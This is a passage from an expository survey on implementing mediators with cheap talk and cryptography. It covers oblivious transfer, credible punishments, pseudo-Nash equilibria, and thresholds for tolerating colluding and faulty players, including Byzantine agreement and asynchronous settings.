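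One-way functions are probably not enough for oblivious transfer. Impagliazzo and Rudich showed in 1989 that a random oracle, an idealised hash function that players can query but not look inside, does not provide it. In *How to Steal Oblivious Transfer from Minicrypt*, Barnum and Heath (2026) introduce a cryptographic tool that players can build from a random oracle. If players could build the same tool from ordinary code, they could use it to obtain oblivious transfer. However, the only known ways to build it from code rely on assumptions at least as strong as those behind public-key encryption, so Barnum and Heath do not show how to get oblivious transfer from a hash function.

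### An open conjecture

Hubáček and colleagues conjecture that the players need oblivious transfer to achieve any payoffs that no mixture of Nash equilibria gives, not just the best payoffs in Chicken. They proved this for perfect protocols, which reveal nothing but the recommendations. A real protocol also leaves a transcript, which could leak information without giving either player a reason to disobey their recommendation.

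For example, suppose each lopsided pair in Chicken has probability 0.4 and (C,C) has probability 0.2, which gives each player an expected payoff of 3.2. After hearing C, Row believes that Column also heard C with probability 1/3, and Row would dare only if that probability exceeded 1/2. The conversation can therefore leak some information without breaking the equilibrium, and the proof for a payoff of 3 1/3 does not apply.

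The conjecture appears to remain open. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (2026), Hubáček and Yeo still cite the 2013 paper and state only that protocols for "interesting classes" of correlated equilibria imply oblivious transfer.

*Computational Two-Party Correlation* (Haitner, Nissim and colleagues, 2021) suggests a partial answer for games with two actions per player. It shows that in an efficient protocol that gives each party one bit, either the two bits look roughly independent to any efficient observer of the transcript, or the parties can use the protocol for key agreement (agreeing on a secret while an eavesdropper hears every message). If the players' actions look independent given the transcript, their payoffs should be roughly those of a mixture of Nash equilibria. Payoffs clearly outside those mixtures should therefore require at least key agreement. Key agreement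 is more than one-way functions are known to provide, but it is not known to be enough for oblivious transfer.

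## Whether the threat against a cheater is credible

In the two-player protocol of Dodis and colleagues, an honest player punishes a cheater by holding it to its minmax payoff, which may hurt the honest player too. Suppose Column in Chicken could also ram Row's car, which gives Row −1 and Column −2 whatever Row does. Row's minmax payoff is now −1, so under the protocol Column must ram if Row cheats. But once Row has cheated, Column does better by daring, which gives it at least 0. If Row realizes this, the threat of ramming does little to deter it from cheating.

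A Nash equilibrium is a more credible punishment, because neither player gains by departing from it. In ordinary Chicken, the minmax threat already leads to a Nash equilibrium, (C,D).

### Empty threats when players cannot break codes

Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring subgame perfection. This means that the players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, even points that the players never reach if they all follow those strategies. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, by Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, uses a small game to show why this requirement does not suit cryptography. Ann picks a random string x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a one-way function that never gives two strings the same value. Bob wins 1 from Ann if he names x, and otherwise pays her 1. He would always win if he had unlimited computing power, but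 with an ordinary computer he can do no noticeably better than guess, so random guessing is a computational Nash equilibrium.

Subgame perfection would require Bob to reply optimally to each possible message. For any given message, a short, efficient program with the right x already written into it beats guessing, but no efficient program beats guessing after most messages. A limit on computing power therefore makes sense only when applied to a player's whole program. Gradwohl and colleagues assume that players choose their programs before the game starts and cannot change them later.

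Requiring optimal play only after most messages would let some empty threats through. Suppose that Ann and Bob each get 2 if both send the message 0, and −2 if exactly one of them does. Otherwise, the payoffs are as before. They plan to avoid 0 and choose at random among the other strings, which gives Ann almost 1. If Ann did send 0, Bob's plan would give both of them −2, although he could give them both 2 by answering 0. The weaker requirement permits this plan because 0 is only one of very many messages. But Ann would do better to send 0, since Bob would then want to answer 0.

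The definition that Gradwohl and colleagues propose looks for such threats directly. A player faces an empty threat if it could gain by departing from the plan, assuming that nobody relies on empty threats from then on. This makes the definition recursive, starting from the last round and working backwards. Formally, player i faces an ε-threat in round R if it has an alternative strategy for that round such that

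E[uᵢ(π)] > E[uᵢ(π′)] + ε

for every threat-free continuation π after the alternative and every threat-free continuation π′ after the planned move. A threat-free Nash equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium in which no player faces such a threat. The margin ε allows for the small chance of breaking the cryptography, and players may use only programs that stay within this margin.

Bob is not playing optimally when he fails to reverse f, but this does not threaten Ann, because she benefits from it. Random guessing therefore passes the test in the original game, as does every Nash equilibrium of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the variant, the plan fails the test because Bob's threat keeps Ann from getting a payoff of 2.

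### Punishing with a Nash equilibrium

Gradwohl and colleagues use this definition to build a protocol for mixtures of Nash equilibria. The players first make a numbered list of 2^ℓ equilibria, repeating those that should be more likely.

1. Row picks ℓ random bits and sends Column a commitment to them, as in the coin toss described earlier.
2. Column replies with ℓ random bits of its own.
3. Row opens the commitment. The players add the two strings bit by bit, modulo 2, and play the equilibrium with the resulting number.

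If a player quits, or Row's opening does not match the commitment, the players play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the offender. In Chicken, one bit is enough to choose between (C,D) and (D,C). If Row loses the toss and refuses to open the commitment, it gets 1, the same as if it had opened it. Column is willing to carry out the punishment because daring is its best reply to C.

The proof also requires that no other mixture of the listed equilibria give both players more. Otherwise, Row could deliberately send a commitment that is easy to read, and Column could use it to bias the draw towards an equilibrium that both prefer. The toss in Chicken meets this condition, since no mixture of Nash equilibria gives both players more than 3. With the mediator, however, each player gets 3 1/3, which this protocol cannot achieve.

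### Recommendations worth less than the punishment

Hubáček and colleagues determined which payoffs two players can reach with credible threats. Let Uᵢ(γ | aᵢ) be the payoff that player i expects from obeying the recommendation aᵢ in a correlated equilibrium γ, and let wᵢ be the player's payoff in its worst Nash equilibrium. They call γ punishable if

Uᵢ(γ | aᵢ) ≥ wᵢ

for both players and every recommendation that can occur. In that case, the players can draw their recommendations with a secure two-party protocol and punish a cheater with its worst Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if a protocol without empty threats achieves some pair of payoffs, a punishable correlated equilibrium gives the same pair.

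The mediator's plan in Chicken passes this test because a player expects 5/2 from obeying after hearing C and 5 after hearing D, both more than the 1 they would get in their worst Nash equilibrium. Two players can therefore average 3 1/3 each using only credible threats, provided they have the cryptographic tools to draw the recommendations.

The condition is necessary because without it a player could gain by revealing its recommendation after the draw. Suppose Row's recommendation gives it a lower expected payoff than its worst Nash equilibrium. Row can wait until both players have their recommendations, then send Column everything it has seen, including its own recommendation. Column now knows everything Row knows. If both then reply optimally, they play a Nash equilibrium, as they would after unencrypted talk. Row therefore gets at least its worst Nash equilibrium payoff, which is more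 than it would have got by obeying. The original plan could prevent the disclosure only if Column threatened to ignore it, and that threat would not be credible.

Changing the order in which players learn their recommendations does not help. If Row learns its recommendation last, it can no longer leave Column uninformed by quitting, but it can still disclose what it knows. The same is true if the players release both recommendations bit by bit. The argument assumes there is always time for one more message before anyone acts. Hubáček and colleagues consider this realistic because players often cannot commit to an outside action, such as a bid in an auction, until long after the protocol ends. They leave open whether some other realistic definition of an empty threat would rule out the disclosure.

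### An equilibrium that both players want but cannot reach

To show that some worthwhile equilibria fail the test, Hubáček and colleagues start with a game in which a mediator is very useful and add one action for each player. Here is an example of their construction, with Row's payoff first and the added actions labelled a₀ and b₀:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |
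| **a₂** | −10, −10 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **a₃** | 3, 0 | −10, −10 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **a₀** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.1, 2.1 |

Without a₀ and b₀, the only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing all three of their actions. They land in one of the −10 cells about a third of the time, and each has an expected payoff of about −2.2. A mediator can avoid those cells by picking (a₁,b₁), (a₁,b₂) and (a₂,b₂) with probability 11/36 each, and (a₂,b₃), (a₃,b₁) and (a₃,b₃) with probability 1/36 each. Row's expected payoff is then 2.25 and Column's is about 2.53. Obeying is optimal for both players, and the worst recommendations, a₃ and b₃, give the player who receives them an expected payoff of 1.5.

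Adding a₀ and b₀ does not disturb the mediator's plan, because a player who switches to the new action while the other obeys gets 0. But it removes the old Nash equilibrium, since a player expecting −2.2 would rather switch and get 0. The only Nash equilibrium is now (a₀,b₀), which gives each player 2.1. Both still prefer the mediator's plan, but a Row who hears a₃ expects only 1.5 from obeying, which is less than the 2.1 Row would get under the worst credible punishment.

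No other punishable equilibrium does better. Each recommendation would have to be worth at least 2.1 to the player who receives it, and a₂ never gives Row more than 2, so the mediator cannot recommend it. Without a₂, Column gets at most 2 from b₂, which rules out b₂. Row then gets at most 2 from a₁, which rules out a₁, and the same reasoning eliminates b₁, a₃ and b₃ in turn, leaving only (a₀,b₀). Both players would agree to the mediator's plan before the draw, but neither can commit to accepting a bad recommendation.

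Hubáček and colleagues' published proof contains a small error. Under its payoffs, a player who alone chooses the added action earns more than by following the worst recommendation, so a player who received that recommendation would disobey even with a mediator. The payoff of 0 used here avoids this problem, and the counterexample still holds.

In *Cryptographically Blinded Games*, Hubáček and Park propose hiding the recommendations from the players. Each player draws an encrypted action and decides whether to play it without knowing what it is. In the example, if Row cannot see that it has drawn a₃, it expects 2.25 from playing the encrypted action and at most 1.94 from choosing its own. The method works for every coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to follow the advice before seeing it. It still needs a weak mediator, but everyone can check what the mediator does.

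### Guesses that almost never succeed

Credible punishments do not stop a player from trying to guess a secret key. The chance of success is tiny, but if computing does not lower the player's payoff, the player loses nothing by trying, so honest play is not an exact best reply. This hardly matters in Chicken, where no payoff exceeds 5, so the expected gain from guessing is negligible. It can matter if the gain from a correct guess grows with the length of the key.

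Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, illustrate the problem with another guessing game. Ann commits to a string of κ bits, where κ is also the security parameter of the commitment scheme. Bob guesses the string and wins 2^ℓ from Ann if he gets ℓ bits right. If the commitment is unbreakable, it is an equilibrium for both to choose at random, and Bob expects to win (3/2)^κ. Suppose instead that he can break a real commitment with probability 2^(−κ/2). This probability is negligible, but the prize for getting every bit right is 2^κ, so trying is worth about 2^(κ/2) to him, and random guessing is no longer even an approximate equilibrium.

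Psomas and colleagues solve this by comparing average payoffs over a limited number of plays instead of expected payoffs. Let Ū be a player's average payoff over m independent plays if it follows the plan, and Ū′ its average if it deviates. The plan is an (m, ε)-pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every deviation,

Pr[Ū′ ≥ Ū] − Pr[Ū ≥ Ū′] ≤ ε.

In the full definition, both m and ε depend on κ. For every constant c ≥ 1, there must be a larger constant d such that, with m = κᵈ plays, the difference is below 1/κᶜ once κ is large enough.

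An even chance of 0 or 2 has an expected payoff of 1, while a lottery that pays 2^(2κ) with probability 2^(−κ) and otherwise nothing has an expected payoff of 2^κ. But if κ is 128, the chance that the lottery pays out even once in a million plays is about 3 × 10⁻³³. The even chance therefore almost certainly has the higher average over those plays, so a player prefers it under pseudo-Nash. If a game's payoffs are bounded and do not depend on κ, the averages approach the expected payoffs as m grows. Psomas and colleagues prove that pseudo-Nash and Nash equilibrium then coincide.

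### Replacing ideal cryptography with real protocols

The main theorem of Psomas and colleagues lets an analyst study a game as if its cryptography were perfect. If a plan is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when the players use an ideal trusted device, it remains one when they replace the device with a real protocol that securely does the same job even if any one player cheats.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some deviation from the real protocol gives a noticeably better average payoff. By the definition of security, a matching deviation with the ideal device produces payoffs that no efficient test can tell apart from the real ones. Comparing averages is an efficient test, so the matching deviation must also be profitable. This contradicts the assumption that the plan was an equilibrium with the device. The theorem covers protocols that rely on hard mathematical problems or secure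 hardware, but not those that assume most players are honest.

An auction shows how a tiny chance of breaking the cryptography could change players' behaviour. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is optimal. Suppose bidders also earn a large reward R for working out who values the item most. The auctioneer publishes the encrypted bids in a scrambled order and opens only the second-highest, to prove the price.

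If everyone bids truthfully, unscrambling the order reveals only who came second. But a bidder who names an enormous price wins the auction and pushes the true highest bid into second place. The auctioneer then opens that bid, and unscrambling the order would reveal whose it is. If the cheater values the item at 90 and the rival values it at 100, the cheater pays 100 and loses 10. With a one-in-a-trillion chance of unscrambling the order, overbidding is profitable if the gain from success, R, exceeds 10 trillion. Truthful bidding would then no longer be a Nash equilibrium, but it would still be a pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

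### Other ways to treat tiny probabilities

Psomas and colleagues compare their concept with the computational Nash equilibrium that Halpern, Pass and Seeman defined in 2016, which still uses expected payoffs and ignores only negligible gains. The older concept applies to a narrower class of games, and a huge prize can upset an equilibrium even if winning it is almost impossible. Psomas and colleagues count this as a weakness, but a player who could win such a prize might reasonably take it into account. If the designer of a protocol can bound the payoffs, longer keys make the expected gain as small as desired, and the older concept is enough. The newer one is most useful when no such bound is known, or when an economist wants to avoid the cryptographic details.

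Halpern and Pass suggested in 2010 that computation should reduce a player's payoff. Even a small reduction makes guessing keys strictly worse than not trying, provided it exceeds the expected gain from guessing. The analyst then has to change the game's payoffs by specifying the reduction for each computation.

A probability that is negligible for very long keys may not be small in practice. Psomas and colleagues unintentionally give an example, a version of Halpern and Teague's secret-sharing protocol that stops after about κ attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/27. Each player gets 2^κ if everyone learns the secret, and 1 if nobody does. The protocol is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium because the chance that every attempt fails, (26/27)^κ, eventually becomes negligible. But with κ = 128, that chance is still about 0.8%, and when it happens every player gets 1 instead of 2^128.

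Pseudo-Nash equilibrium also does not require threats to be credible. As in Nash equilibrium, players choose complete strategies at the outset, and a punishment that nobody has to carry out does not affect anyone's average payoff. In the version of Chicken where Column can ram Row's car, the protocol would meet this definition even though Column would never want to carry out its threat. Gradwohl and colleagues address credibility, but only for two players. They note that extending their definition to larger groups would be difficult because some players might collude.

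## How many colluding and faulty players can be tolerated

In a large group, some players may collude and others may behave unpredictably. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, sharing files was a burden to users and brought them nothing, yet the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) uses this example to argue that protocols should tolerate players whose motives the designer has misjudged. It proves the first general results on replacing the mediator in a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, which withstands k self-interested colluders and t unpredictable players at once. A later paper on lower bounds by Abraham and colleagues improves some of these results and proves that the thresholds cannot be lowered in general.

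### Five thresholds

The table gives the number of players n that each set of tools requires. All five results assume that every pair of players has a private channel and that messages arrive in fixed rounds. The last two columns show the smallest group that can tolerate one self-interested player, first alone and then with one faulty player.

| Players | Further requirements | Equilibrium | Number of rounds | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
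|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | None | Exact | Fixed maximum | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Punishment strategy, known payoffs | Exact | No maximum; the average does not depend on payoffs | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | Broadcast channel | Epsilon | Fixed maximum | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography, punishment strategy, known payoffs | Epsilon | No maximum; the average depends on payoffs | 2 | 5 |
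| n > k + t | Cryptography, PKI, known payoffs | Epsilon | No maximum; the average depends on payoffs, and also on epsilon if there is no punishment | 2 | 3 |

The number of rounds also grows with the length of the longest chain of operations that the players must carry out one after another to compute the mediator's rule.

If one player is self-interested and another is faulty, a group of seven needs only private channels to replace the mediator. A group of six also needs a threat that works against two players at once. Its members must know one another's payoffs, and they can no longer set a maximum length for the conversation. A group of five needs either a broadcast channel or cryptography with a threat, and it achieves only an approximate equilibrium. A group of three or four needs a PKI, so its members have to trust whoever set it up.

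In some respects, five players with a broadcast channel can do better than six with only private channels. The five can manage without a punishment, without knowledge of payoffs and within a fixed maximum length, none of which is possible for the six.

Sometimes no punishment can exist. With three players and k = t = 1, a single player would need the power to punish the other two. But that player might be the faulty one and punish them for no reason. A 1-immune equilibrium rules out such harm, so it also rules out the punishment. The same conflict arises whenever n ≤ k + 2t.

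### Correcting some lies and punishing others

The second threshold counts each faulty player three times but each self-interested player only twice. The group only has to detect lies by self-interested players, because the threat of punishment deters them. It has to correct lies by faulty players, who may not care about being punished.

Suppose again that k = t = 1 and the players are recovering a secret from its shares. Two players must not be able to learn the secret by combining their shares, so the shares must lie on a quadratic, which takes three points to determine.

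- **Seven players.** If two players lie, five points still lie on the true quadratic, and the group can correct both lies as in BGW.
- **Six players.** If one player lies, five points still lie on the true quadratic and the group can correct the lie. If two lie, only four do. A wrong quadratic cannot pass through five points, because three of them would have to be true. The players therefore either find the right secret or know that two of them have lied, and then they carry out the punishment.
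- **Five players.** If one player lies, four points lie on the true quadratic, so the group has to accept any quadratic through four points. But two liars can shift their shares so that these fit a wrong quadratic together with two true shares. It then looks as if the remaining honest player lied.

Six players cannot simply punish everyone whenever a share is false, because one faulty player could then trigger the punishment and hurt the others. The same counting argument gives n > 2k + 3t for any k and t.

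With a broadcast channel, the tags described earlier expose false shares, so an honest majority is enough, but the equilibrium is only approximate.

### Byzantine agreement

To prove that smaller groups can fail, Abraham and colleagues use Byzantine agreement, a problem that Pease, Shostak and Lamport introduced in 1980. In Halpern's description, a general and his soldiers must decide whether to attack or retreat, but any of them, including the general, may be a traitor. The loyal soldiers must all make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, they must follow his preference. This is easy with a mediator, because the general can tell the mediator his preference and the mediator can tell everyone else.

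In a version without a general, each player starts with a bit. The honest players must all output the same bit, and if they all started with the same bit, they must output that bit. Three players cannot do this reliably by talking in private if one of them may be faulty.

To see why, we can run two copies of each player's program. Copies 1, 2 and 3 start with 0, and copies 1′, 2′ and 3′ start with 1. They sit in a circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 1′, 2′, 3′, and each exchanges messages only with its two neighbours. Every copy has one neighbour playing each of the other two roles, so it can run its program as usual. Any two neighbours are in the same situation as two honest players facing a faulty third player who simulates the other four copies. The protocol therefore has to make each neighbouring pair behave correctly.

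| Neighbours | Faulty player | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | Both 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | Both 0 |
| 3 and 1′ | 2 | The same bit |
| 1′ and 2′ | 3 | Both 1 |
| 2′ and 3′ | 1 | Both 1 |
| 3′ and 1 | 2 | The same bit |

These requirements conflict. Copy 3 must output 0 and copy 1′ must output 1, yet the two must agree, so at least one of the requirements in the second, third and fourth rows fails. Likewise, copy 3′ must output 1 and copy 1 must output 0, yet they must agree, so at least one of the requirements in the other three rows fails. Every run of the circle therefore has at least two failures.

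Each of the three players is the faulty one in two rows. The expected number of failures across all rows is at least two, so for at least one player, the failure probabilities in its two rows add up to at least 2/3.

### A game that rewards disagreement

Byzantine agreement assumes that some players are faulty, whereas players in a game choose whether to misbehave. Abraham and colleagues therefore design payoffs so that players gain from misbehaving only if it prevents the others from agreeing.

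In the version for three players, each player's type is a random bit. Each player chooses G (good) or B (bad), and a player who chooses G also outputs a bit. The outcome is good if at least two players choose G and output the same bit, but if they all have the same type, that bit must match it. If the outcome is good, the players who chose G and that bit get 1, and anyone else gets 0. Otherwise, those who chose G get 0 and those who chose B get 16.

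A mediator can collect the three bits and tell everyone the majority. If all players report honestly, choose G and output what they hear, each gets 1. If one player deviates, the other two still output the same bit. If those two started with the same bit, they form the majority, so the mediator sends that bit whatever the deviator reports. The outcome is always good and the deviator gets at most 1, so honesty and obedience are an equilibrium.

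Suppose the players replace the mediator with some cheap-talk protocol. By the argument about the circle, one player has two rows whose failure probabilities add up to at least 2/3. This player can choose B, pick one of those two rows at random and simulate the four copies outside it.

The deviator does not know the others' bits, but those bits match the chosen row with probability 1/4. When they do, the others fail to agree with an average probability of at least 1/3. The deviator therefore prevents agreement at least 1/12 of the time and has an expected payoff of at least 16/12, or 1 1/3. Following the protocol yields only 1, so the protocol is not an equilibrium, nor even an epsilon-implementation for any epsilon below 1/3. Abraham and colleagues cite an unpublished manuscript by Karlin and Yao for a stronger lower bound of 1/6 on the probability of failure, which raises the deviator's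 expected payoff to at least 2 2/3.

The honest players cannot stop this with a threat. If they notice something wrong and choose B themselves, the outcome is bad and the deviator gets 16.

The attack works only because the deviator can send conflicting messages to its two neighbours. A broadcast channel prevents this. So does a PKI, because the deviator cannot forge the signatures of the players it simulates. Encryption without a PKI does not help, because the deviator can create new keys for the simulated copies and neither neighbour can check them.

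The fourth row of the table must therefore include a punishment strategy. Abraham and colleagues' theorem includes one, although their summary of the results suggests that a punishment only shortens the conversation. The three-player game shows that it can be essential. The two-player case is an exception because the players can send each other their keys.

Bárány's three-player example, described earlier, already showed that three players sometimes need a punishment. Abraham and colleagues point out that his argument covers only exact implementation and that it is unclear how to extend it to larger groups. Forges avoided the need for a punishment in his example by allowing a continuum of messages. This would not help in the game with G and B, because the deviator can simulate the other copies whatever messages they use.

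### Other versions of the agreement problem

The remaining proofs about private channels change what the players must agree on, and usually put groups of players in the circle instead of individuals.

When n ≤ 3k + 3t, no single protocol works for every set of payoffs, even if a punishment exists. The proof uses weak Byzantine agreement, in which players who all start with the same bit must output it only if nobody is faulty. The circle of copies is now much longer, and half of it starts with 0 and half with 1. Copies in the middle of each half act before information from the other half can reach them, so they output their own starting bit. Somewhere between the two middles, a pair of neighbours must therefore fail to agree.

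A deviator can reproduce this failure only by guessing the other players' coin tosses, so the attempt rarely succeeds. But the chance of success is positive and does not depend on the payoffs, so the attempt is worthwhile if the reward for preventing agreement is large enough. A designer who knows the reward can adapt the protocol to it, but this is not possible when the same protocol must work for all payoffs.

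**Correcting or detecting.** When n ≤ 2k + 3t and at least one player may be faulty, the players cannot solve a problem that Abraham and colleagues call Detect/Agree. If at most t players are faulty, the honest players must agree on a bit. If more are faulty, the honest players must either agree or all announce that they have detected cheating. With five players and k = t = 1, the circle consists of a single player and two pairs. As with the five shares, the honest players cannot tell whether one player lied and they must correct the lie, or two lied and they must punish them. In the corresponding game, a coalition can cause a failure at least 1/20 of the time, so a large enough payoff from failure makes cheating profitable despite the threat of punishment.

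**Agreeing on what a leader said.** When n ≤ k + 3t, encryption is not enough without a PKI. Suppose one player, the leader, holds a bit. If the leader is honest and at most t players are faulty, every honest player must adopt the leader's bit. If up to k + t players are faulty, some honest players may adopt no bit, but no two may adopt opposite bits. With four players and k = t = 1, an honest player who hears conflicting reports cannot tell whether the leader and an accomplice gave different players different bits or one faulty player misreported an honest leader's bit. With a PKI, the leader could sign its bit so that nobody could misreport it. With five players and a punishment strategy, the players can in effect create their own PKI during the conversation.

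### Coalitions of half the players

If half the players may collude, a broadcast channel does not help either. *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol* (Heller, 2005) constructs a protocol that withstands coalitions of fewer than half the players and implements a large set of correlated equilibria. It also shows that, in general, no protocol withstands coalitions of exactly half. An earlier version, *A minority-proof cheap-talk protocol*, describes the protocol as universal and as using only private channels between pairs of players. With no faulty players, the limit is the same as in the second row of the table, n > 2k.

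The limit comes from the two-player case, where one player is already half the group. The mediator's plan for Chicken, which never leads to (D,D), shows how much a player can gain in this case. After any conversation, the players' choices are independent given what they said, so (D,D) could occur if both might still play D. To rule this out, at least one of them must be certain to play C, and the other can work out that this is so.

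The mediator's plan leads to (C,C) a third of the time. In at least half of these cases, one particular player, say Row, is certain to play C. Column can then dare and get 5 instead of 4. Column has this opportunity in at least 1/6 of all conversations, so its expected gain is at least 1/6, and no epsilon-implementation exists for any epsilon below 1/6.

Shamir, Rivest and Adleman proved a similar result in 1981. Their proof and Heller's assume that both players know when the conversation is over. Abraham and colleagues drop this assumption by choosing a round by which both players have almost certainly acted and making the deviator wait until then. To extend the result to larger groups with faulty players, they construct a game in which the mediator gives the players shares of Row's and Column's actions. A coalition of k + t players can then take over one side's action and play as if it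 were a single player of Chicken.

### How long the conversation must last

When n ≤ 2(k + t), cryptography can still make an epsilon-implementation possible, but the number of rounds must now depend on the payoffs, epsilon, or both. This is because players may learn the result gradually, and one of them can quit once it has learned more than the others.

Suppose two players hold shares of a secret number from 0 to 6, with tags that expose false shares. At the start, each has a 1/7 chance of guessing the number. Let b be the average number of rounds the protocol takes. It ends within 2b rounds at least half the time, so after 2b rounds each player's chance of guessing right is at least 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/7 = 4/7.

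In any round, a player can withhold its own message, read the other's message and quit. Its lead is then its chance of guessing right after the round minus the other player's chance before the round. Each player has one lead per round, which makes 4b leads in 2b rounds. The leads sum to the total increase in both players' chances, which is at least 6/7, so at least one lead is 3/(14b) or more.

How much this lead is worth depends on the payoffs.

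- **No punishment.** Suppose a player gets 2 if only it is right, 0 if only the other is right, and 1 otherwise. Quitting then pays 1 plus the lead, while finishing the protocol pays 1. To keep the gain below epsilon, b must be at least 3/(14ε). For an epsilon of 0.01, the players need more than 21 rounds on average, and halving epsilon doubles this number.
- **With a punishment.** Suppose a player gets M if only it is right, −M if only the other is right, 1 if both are and 0 if neither is. Choosing a number at random now punishes a cheater. But quitting pays at least M times the lead, so b must be at least about 3M/14 if epsilon is small. If M is 1,000, the players need about 214 rounds.

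These bounds hold even if the players have limited computing power and can use a broadcast channel. They also rule out the two-player protocols that Urbano and Vila proposed in 2002 and 2004, whose length does not depend on the payoffs.

Three players with a punishment avoid the problem if any two shares are enough to recover the secret. Withholding a share then gives a player no advantage, because the other two can recover the secret without it. A player can gain only by getting a false share accepted. In the protocol from 2006, the players need two attempts on average, and the payoffs affect only the length of the tags. With M = 1,000 and the other payoffs unchanged, a false share must have less than a 1 in 1,999 chance of passing the check, which requires arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 1,999. Making M a thousand times larger would add about ten bits to each tag but no rounds, whereas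 two players would need a thousand times as many rounds.

### What the lower bounds leave open

Each lower bound means that no protocol works for at least one game, so other games below the threshold may still have one. For example, two players who both want to know the product of their types can tell each other their types, even though the first three thresholds in the table require more than two players. In Chicken, talk alone is enough to implement the public coin toss, but not the mediator's plan. The bounds on running time also do not apply to every two-player game. The protocol of Dodis and colleagues takes five messages whatever the payoffs, because when players have no private information, the threat of a bad outcome still deters a player who has learned its recommendation.

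A group that falls below a threshold therefore has to examine its own game. The thresholds matter most to someone designing a general-purpose protocol without knowing which games people will use it for.

Abraham and colleagues left several questions open, including whether a broadcast channel could give an exact equilibrium when n > 2k + 2t. They assumed that every player can talk directly to every other and that faulty players may do anything, although in practice the possible faults may be more limited.

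They also required only a Nash equilibrium. They expected their protocols to be sequential equilibria if the punishment is a Nash equilibrium, but had not checked this carefully. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* has since settled the case without punishments for coalitions without faulty players. Its theorem also implies that, when n > 3k, the outcomes players can reach by talking in a sequential equilibrium are exactly the k-resilient communication equilibria.

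The case of three players with a punishment is less clear. According to the same paper, a small change repairs Ben-Porath's proof for more than three players, but this does not cover the three-player case that made his theorem notable.

The first row of the table has otherwise not changed since 2006, and *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) restates it in its original form. But it depends on messages arriving in fixed rounds. If they can be delayed without limit, the requirement for coalitions rises from n > 3k to n > 4k.

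## Messages that may be delayed without limit

In a protocol with fixed rounds, a player who has not received an expected message by the end of a round knows that the sender has failed to follow the protocol. On an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, so a silent player may have quit or may just have a slow connection. Halpern considers both markets and the internet to be asynchronous.

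If up to k + t players may misbehave, the others can't safely wait for more than n − k − t messages, because the rest may never come. But the missing players may all be honest, and k + t of the messages that did arrive may be lies. A mediator has the same limit. With nine players and k = t = 1, it has to make its recommendations once seven players have reported, even if this means ignoring the types of two honest players.

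### Equilibrium against every scheduler

The probabilities of different message delays are very hard to estimate, so players can't easily use them to find an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and Halpern instead imagine a scheduler that decides when each player moves and when each message arrives. The scheduler sees who writes to whom but can't read the messages. It must eventually deliver every message and give every player a turn, but can otherwise choose any timing.

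A plan σ is a k-resilient equilibrium in this setting if no coalition can profit from deviating under any scheduler. For every coalition K of up to k players, every alternative plan τ for its members and every scheduler e, at least one member i must satisfy

uᵢ(τ, σ₋ₖ, e) ≤ uᵢ(σ, e),

where σ₋ₖ is the plan of the players outside K and the coalition may pool its members' types. Immunity and robustness must likewise hold under every scheduler.

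Requiring the equilibrium to hold under every scheduler is a strong condition, because deviators can in effect cooperate with the scheduler. A player can signal to the scheduler by sending itself a certain number of empty messages, and the scheduler can reply by choosing how many of them to deliver.

A player's expected payoff in equilibrium therefore cannot depend on the scheduler. Suppose a player expected a payoff of 3 under one scheduler and 4 under another. A third scheduler could act like the second if the player sends itself an empty message and like the first otherwise. The player would gain by sending that message, so the plan would not be an equilibrium.

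### Matching a set of outcomes

Delays can still affect what the players do, as long as their payoffs stay the same. Suppose each player gets a payoff of 1 if all choose the same side of the road, and 0 otherwise. A mediator tells everyone to choose left if player 1's message arrives before player 2's, and right if it arrives later. Some schedulers make everyone choose left, others make everyone choose right, and one that tosses coins can produce any mixture of the two.

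A cheap-talk protocol must therefore match a set of distributions over joint actions, not a single one. It implements the mediator's plan if the set of distributions it can produce under all possible schedulers equals the set the mediator's plan can produce. In an epsilon-implementation, every distribution in each set must be within epsilon of some distribution in the other.

A weak implementation only has to avoid producing anything new. In the example, a protocol in which everyone always chooses left qualifies. A weak implementation may be all the players want, and it can take far fewer messages, because a full implementation has to reproduce the effect of every possible pattern of delays.

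### Default moves and wills

A player may wait forever for a message that nobody sent, or go on talking forever. To define the payoffs, the game has to specify an action for such a player. One option is a default move, which the rules impose on anyone who never acts. The other, from Aumann and Hart, is to let each player's strategy specify an action to take if the conversation never ends, like a will that an executor carries out.

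The choice matters in Chicken. Suppose the default move is C and Column can keep Row waiting forever. Row then plays C, so Column can play D and get 5. If Row can instead use a will to instruct its executor to play D, Column gets at most 1 by stalling. A default move of D would deter Column just as well.

Wills make sense only where someone can carry them out. In practice, an executor cannot wait forever for a message, so it needs a deadline. If the deadline is too early, the executor would punish players for a slow connection.

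### Four thresholds

The table gives the thresholds that Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and Halpern proved to be sufficient. The players have private channels but no cryptography.

| Players | Implementation | Further requirements | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 4k + 4t | Exact | None | 5 | 9 |
| n > 3k + 3t | Epsilon | A known limit on payoffs | 4 | 7 |
| n > 3k + 4t | Exact | Wills, known payoffs, punishment that works against k + t players | 4 | 8 |
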